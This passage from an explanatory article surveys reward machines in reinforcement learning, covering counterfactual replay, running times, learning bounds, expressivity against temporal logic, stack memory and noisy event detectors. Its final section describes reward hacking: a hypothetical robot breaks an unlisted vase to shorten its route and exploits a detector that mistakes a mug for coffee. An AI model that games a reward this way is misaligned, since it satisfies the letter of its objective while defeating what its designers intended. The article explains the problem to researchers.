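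The difference depends on whether a step taken in one machine state is useful for learning about another. In the first task, a robot heading for B may reach A by accident. The step gets no reward, but CRM also replays it as if the robot had been heading for A, which makes it a success. In the second task, an untrained robot stays near the start and never reaches F, so CRM can replay its steps in all six machine states without finding a reward. HRM gives a bonus at each of the five points, so it has rewards to learn from early on. Because the robot should keep running at every point, finishing each stage quickly is also close to the best policy for the whole task.

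### Running time

CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment, but they usually need more computation for each step. The article reports these average running times without shaping, which made little difference:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
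| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, back and forth | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

The extra running time grows with the number of machine states. The single water-world task has only three states, and CRM takes about 10% longer than the baseline. With all ten tasks, it takes more than seven times as long. HalfCheetah shows no such slowdown, and HRM was the fastest method there. The machines in those tasks are small and a graphics processor handles larger batches in parallel, which may explain why CRM takes little extra time, but not why HRM is faster than the baseline.

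Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to collect experience. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and causes wear, so the extra computation matters little by comparison. In a fast simulator, the baseline could use the same hours to take many more steps, though this would not have helped in the back-and-forth task, where 30 million steps were not enough.

### Other algorithms and other tasks

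In *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, Sun and Lespérance later repeated the HalfCheetah back-and-forth task ten times with CRM and HRM and got results consistent with the originals. They then combined CRM with two newer algorithms. One of these, soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, needed 150,000 steps to reach a level that took DDPG up to 20 times as long. It also completed up to 11 laps per episode, three more than DDPG.

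The other algorithm, a successor to DDPG called TD3, failed with CRM, although it could learn the easier tasks without CRM. Sun and Lespérance suggest this may be because TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, which could make it undervalue the actions that advance the machine, and because it adds noise to actions during training. But their version of SAC also uses the lower of two estimates, so using the lower estimate can't be the whole explanation. They used the same settings for all the algorithms, so better tuning might help. Still, an off-policy algorithm won't necessarily work well with CRM.

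They also tested a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. Only CRM with SAC or DDPG earned significant rewards there. HRM did badly, which Sun and Lespérance attribute to a wider gap between finishing each stage quickly and doing the whole task well.

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, by Camacho, Varley and colleagues at Google, tested reward machines on a simulated robot arm that sees its workspace through a camera. The researchers gave a DQN agent the machine state and shaped rewards, but did not use CRM. One task was to stack one red block on another. An agent given only shaped rewards often confused picking up with putting down, even though the image shows whether one or two blocks are on the table and so, in principle, already contains what the machine state would add. With two blocks on the table, picking up should be worth 0.147 more than putting down.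 The agent without the machine state estimated a difference of 0.017, and the agent with it estimated 0.131.

In a variation, the blocks changed colour whenever the arm was holding one, and the agent without the machine state then did as well as the agent with it. The machine state apparently helped by making the stage of the task easy to see. In a longer task with three blocks, the agent with both the machine state and reward shaping needed 2,000 training steps. With shaping alone, it needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and with the machine state alone, it never learned a good policy.

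So shaping helped a neural network here, unlike in the water world. One difference is the sign of the potential. Camacho, Varley and colleagues gave higher potentials to states closer to the goal, so progress earns zero and wasted steps earn less than zero. With the 2022 article's potential, a wasted step earns a small positive reward, which gives a network whose outputs start near zero an incentive to waste steps. This may explain the poor results in the water world, but neither experiment compared the two signs.

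*Continuous-Time Reward Machines*, by Falah, Guha and Trivedi, extends CRM to environments where each action takes a random amount of time, with an average that depends on the machine state. For instance, an ambulance may travel faster once it is carrying a package for the hospital. Because the machine specifies these averages, the agent can correct the duration of each synthetic experience. The counterfactual method beat the baseline on all four test problems, and it did about as well when the agent had to estimate the averages itself.

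Reward shaping helped in three of the four domains. Falah and colleagues say that shaping adds little when the reward machine is small, but it sped up learning in a delivery task whose machine has only three states.

*About Time* (2025) covers tasks with deadlines and minimum waiting times. Its agent replays each step with different clock readings and delays instead of different machine states. This raised returns and shortened episodes in two small test environments, one with a taxi and one with a frozen lake.

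None of these extensions solves the problem in the chain task, where no replayed step earns a reward. *Do It for HER* (2026) proposes combining CRM with hindsight experience replay, which can learn from failed attempts. The method stores one copy of each attempt per machine state, then a second version of each copy with a changed goal.

### Bounds on learning speed

The mathematical results support the idea behind CRM, but they apply to other algorithms. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* analyses QR-Max, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. QR-Max treats the outcome of an action as known once it has tried the action often enough in the same environment state, whatever the machine state was. With S environment states, A actions and Q machine states, the amount it has to learn is

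S · A · m + S · Q

where m is the number of tries required and the machine is deterministic. A learner that treats every pair of environment and machine state separately needs S · Q · A · m. For an office with 108 cells, four actions, ten machine states and m = 39, the value in the paper's experiments, the totals are 17,928 and 168,480. The paper proves that, with high probability, the number of steps on which QR-Max acts noticeably worse than optimally is at most polynomial in these quantities.

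The experiments used extended versions of the office world with unreliable movement. This table gives the average number of steps each method needed to match an optimal policy:

| Task | R-Max, ignoring the structure | QRM | QR-Max | QR-Max given the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 grid | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| Office with decorations, 12 × 9 grid | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
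| Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 grid | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

QR-Max with the machine was 12 to 72 times faster than the best rival method on each task.

The last row shows a limit of QRM, and therefore of CRM with a table. Coffee from one machine is worth 1,000 on delivery, and coffee from the nearer machine is worth 1. QRM spent millions of steps delivering the coffee worth 1. It shares what it learns across reward machine states, but it relies on occasional random moves to find anything new. QR-Max treats untried actions as valuable, so it tries them.

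Bourel and colleagues, whose regret bounds also concern a model-based learner, show how much a machine can help at best. For deterministic machines, their bounds improve on those of methods that ignore the structure by at least a factor of √Q, and by up to Q^(3/2) in favourable cases. They also prove that for some environments every algorithm must have a regret of at least

c · √(D · O · A · T)

where c is a constant and D, O, A and T mean the same as in their upper bounds. This holds even if the agent knows the machine and its rewards from the start. The machine describes the task, but the agent still has to explore the environment.

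For tasks with episodes of fixed length H, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024), by Lin and Zhang, gives a bound on regret whose main term grows as √(H · O · A · T). This term doesn't depend on the number of machine states, so in the long run a more complicated machine need not slow learning down. But the bound also includes the term 2500 · H² · O² · A^(3/2), before logarithmic factors. For an office with 108 cells (O), four actions (A) and episodes of 100 steps (H), this is more than two trillion. The bound therefore describes how regret grows in the very long run and cannot predict results in experiments of the size reported here.

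## What the machine can express and what the designer must supply

A reward machine has a finite number of states, which limits what it can record about the past. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, one state is enough for any Markovian reward, because that state can hold the ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′). With more states, the reward can also depend on history, as long as a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the relevant histories. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "any number of steps, then coffee, then any number of steps, then the office". Such patterns can express loops, conditions, subtasks in any order and safety rules, but not an unlimited count of visits to a place.

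A reward machine can easily express the task "visit A three times". The machine starts in u₀, each visit to A moves it to the next state, and the third visit gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The same design works for a thousand visits, but it would need a thousand states.

No reward machine can express a task in which the agent may visit A any number of times and must then visit C the same number of times. Take any machine with n states, and consider the n + 1 histories in which the agent visits A once, twice, and so on up to n + 1 times. At least two of these histories, with i and j visits, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on, the same events produce the same rewards in both. If the agent now visits C exactly i times, the machine should give the reward in the first history but not in the second, which is impossible.

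With a time limit, a large enough machine can count visits to A, because an agent that has only 100 steps cannot visit A more than 100 times.

The designer's choice of events also limits what the machine can express. The machine changes state only in response to the labels it receives, so two histories with identical labels lead to the same machine state.

### Comparison with temporal logic

Many researchers specify tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, including LTL and reward machines. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.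 The comparison uses whole rankings, not only the best policy, because training often stops short of the optimum, and an objective that ranks mediocre policies correctly is then more useful.

"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" compares 17 formalisms for specifying what an agent should achieve. It proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each express a task that the other cannot. It also argues that none of the 17 can both express everything the others can and be straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

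The difference seems to come from how LTL and reward machines score policies. Under LTL, a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula, so each trajectory either succeeds or fails. A reward machine can give different rewards for different outcomes, and discounting makes an early delivery worth more than a late one. But discounting also gives the distant future almost no weight, which is a handicap for a task like "from some point on, stay at A forever", where only the distant future matters.

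In their comparison, Subramani and colleagues rank only policies that choose actions from the environment state alone. In the coffee task, such a policy could at best choose at random between the two moves it needs at cell (4, 6). Agents trained with reward machines normally observe the machine state as well, so a designer cannot use the result to determine which tasks they could learn.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), an Oxford thesis released online in February 2026, instead treats reward machines as equivalent to regular expressions, limited to finite-horizon properties and strictly weaker than LTL. This is right for the task of staying at A forever, since no finite record of the agent's behaviour can confirm that it will stay there.

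But "strictly weaker" seems too strong. Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that LTL cannot express the requirement that something holds at every second step, with no restriction on the steps in between. A reward machine with two alternating states can penalise every violation of that requirement. Reward machines can also describe endless tasks, such as making the HalfCheetah robot run back and forth. Shao cites a 2024 result by Le and colleagues that connects LTL objectives to reward machines when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. So at least part of the gap comes from discounting rather than from the machine.

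### Adding a stack

Toro Icarte and his co-authors left more powerful memory to future work. Bester and colleagues added counters to the machine in 2024, and Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues added a stack in 2025 in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*. A stack is a pile of symbols with only the top one accessible. The machine's next move depends on its state, the current event and the top symbol, which the move can remove or replace with any string of symbols. To compare the number of visits to A and C, the machine adds a symbol for each visit to A and removes one for each visit to C.

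A stack can do more than a single counter, and two counters can do more than a stack because they can simulate any computer program. But the agent has to learn what to do for everything the memory might contain, and the number of possibilities can grow very quickly.

In the maze task of Varricchione and colleagues, the agent must find a treasure and then return to its starting point by exactly the same path. The machine stores each outward move on the stack, so the correct next move on the way back is always the reverse of the top symbol. Paths of at most ten moves in four directions can produce up to (4¹¹ − 1)/3 = 1,398,101 different stacks, but an agent that observes only the top symbol has to distinguish five cases, the four directions and an empty stack.

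In the maze, the agent needs to see only the top symbol of the stack, but other tasks can require more. For example, a cleaning robot with a list of rooms on its stack can fetch all its supplies in one trip only if it sees the whole list.

Varricchione and colleagues also adapted CRM. Their version replays each step for every combination of machine state and stack content that has come up in training so far. It helped in two tasks:

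- In a letter task, the agent visits A until the cell turns into B, and must then visit C as many times as it visited A. The agents with counterfactual replay learned fastest. An agent that observed the whole stack solved the task with replay but not without it.
- In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid with eight deliveries per episode, replay again gave the fastest learning. Agents trained on four deliveries could also complete eight in testing.

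In the treasure maze, replay required so many updates that training ran out of time on the 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. Ordinary Q-learning using only the top symbol of the stack solved both. Ordinary CRM also needs more computation as the machine grows, but a stack increases the computation far more.

The letter task hardly needs a stack in practice. Each visit to A has a 50% chance of turning the cell into B, so only about one episode in a thousand requires more than ten visits. An ordinary reward machine that counts to ten would need 21 non-terminal states, 11 for counting up and 10 for counting down. The maze gives a stronger reason to use a stack because an ordinary machine would need a separate state for every path.

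### When the detectors are wrong

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors, which they call unrealistic for many real-world problems. They say it is unclear what the next machine state should be when a detector may have failed.

Suppose the coffee detector fires while the agent is in an empty corridor. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and no transition leads back. The agent then follows its policy for u₁, walks to the office without coffee and receives a reward of 1. Even if the detector gives a false alarm on only 1% of steps, an agent that wanders for 100 steps has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

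One remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. Their sensor fires 99% of the time when coffee is present and 1% of the time when it isn't. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the cells, the sensor would fire correctly on 198 of the 200 visits to coffee cells and falsely on 106 of the other 10,600. Only 198 of the 304 signals, or about 65%, would be real, so after one signal the agent should still assign a probability of about 35% to being in u₀.

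The next step causes trouble. If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor keeps firing, the probabilities change as follows:

| Signals so far | Probability of u₀ | Probability of u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.651 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.957 |

The calculation treats each step as a new 65% chance of finding coffee, even though the cell either has coffee or doesn't, and staying there longer doesn't change that. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Li, Chen and colleagues addressed this problem by training a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to estimate the machine state. Parac and colleagues point out that this training requires correct labels. They kept the simpler calculation and found that the flaw made little practical difference in their experiments.

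A cruder option is to accept an event whenever its probability exceeds some threshold. Parac and colleagues tried this with sensors whose signals were right 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing about the task.

Krug and Neider remove the labelling function. In their symbolic reward machines, each transition has a condition on the environment state itself, such as 2 ≤ x < 3 for a coordinate x. The user can write the machine or let an algorithm learn it. The algorithm starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent until an episode produces a reward that differs from the machine's output. It then passes all such episodes to a solver, which looks for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces every observed reward. The user still has to choose the general form of the conditions, but the solver fills in the numbers.

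In their experiments, this approach outperformed standard reinforcement learning and matched existing reward-machine methods. The conditions they tested are ranges of values, which suit an agent that observes its own coordinates. They would suit a robot with a camera less well, because no simple range of pixel values corresponds to "holding a coffee", so that robot would probably still need a detector.

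### Who writes the machine

The designer can write a task in a formal language and translate it into a reward machine instead of drawing the machine by hand. Camacho and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this for several languages, including versions of LTL, and Middleton and colleagues built a tool for some of these translations in 2020. The same learning methods work whichever of these languages the designer chooses.

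However, a short formula can produce a large machine. For the water-world task with three pairs of touches in any order, the formula needs one clause per pair. The machine must record which of three stages the agent has reached in each pair, so it has 3³ − 1 = 26 non-terminal states. With ten pairs it would need 59,048, and CRM would make that many updates at every step.

An agent can also learn the machine from experience. Most methods for this assume correct labels and look for a small machine that fits every episode so far. If the labels are unreliable, the machine would have to fit the sensor errors too. Parac and colleagues' method therefore draws ten plausible versions of each episode's events and searches for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of versions it fits. The agent trains with this machine until the machine predicts success and failure too poorly, and then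 the search starts again.

On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with a correct handwritten one, even when sensor signals were right only 80% of the time. They took longer to train because they had to find the machine first. On the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, the method was reliable when signals were right 90% of the time, but not at 80%.

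Longer tasks were harder still. When signals were 80% accurate, agents did well with sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. This is to be expected because the method needs some episodes with correct labels, and at that accuracy three signals are all correct about half the time and five only about a third of the time. The search also took up more of the training time, averaging 27% for the four-place task at 80% and reaching 75% in the worst case.

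In one experiment on the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. All three detectors were noisy, and the software ended an episode once the estimated probability that the task was finished exceeded 50%. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false events accumulated at every step and could end the episode too early. They accumulated more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one for noisy labels.

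These results depend on the agent always knowing when an episode is over and whether it succeeded, so somebody still has to judge success correctly. A learned machine can also fit every episode but miss part of the task. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after it has been to the coffee machine. The method would learn "go to the office" and leave out the coffee, because the shorter description fits everything the agent has seen. In a building where the office door is open, an agent using that machine could earn its reward without getting coffee.

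Language models can also write the reward machine, as in Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM. The designer then doesn't have to learn a formal language, and a person can read a small machine and correct it. But if the task description leaves something out, the machine may well lack it too.

### Rewards that miss the designer's intention

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change in the environment, and that an agent may find unintended ways to maximise its reward. They write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem", although such machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time. They also mention Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' view that a handwritten reward function is only evidence of what the designer wanted.

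For example, suppose the designer has listed decorations as an event, and someone later puts a glass vase in the office corridor. The shortest delivery route goes over the vase and takes four steps, while the route around it takes six. Since "vase" is not on the list of events, the labelling function returns the empty set when the agent steps on it. The machine stays in u₁ and the reward is 0, as for any other step.

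With γ = 0.9, the route over the vase has a return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the route around it 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The optimal policy is therefore to break the vase. CRM would help the agent learn this policy sooner, and reward shaping would not prevent it, because shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The designer can easily fix this by adding "vase" to the events, with a transition to the terminal state, or by subtracting a penalty in the reward functions of u₀ and u₁. But somebody has to think of the vase first, and a real building contains many objects that nobody would think to list.

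Detectors can create a similar problem. Suppose the coffee detector always mistakes a certain brown mug for a cup of coffee. This error happens in the same place every time, so the agent can learn to use it. If the route to the office past the mug is shorter than the route past the coffee machine, the optimal policy is to visit the mug and then enter the office without coffee.
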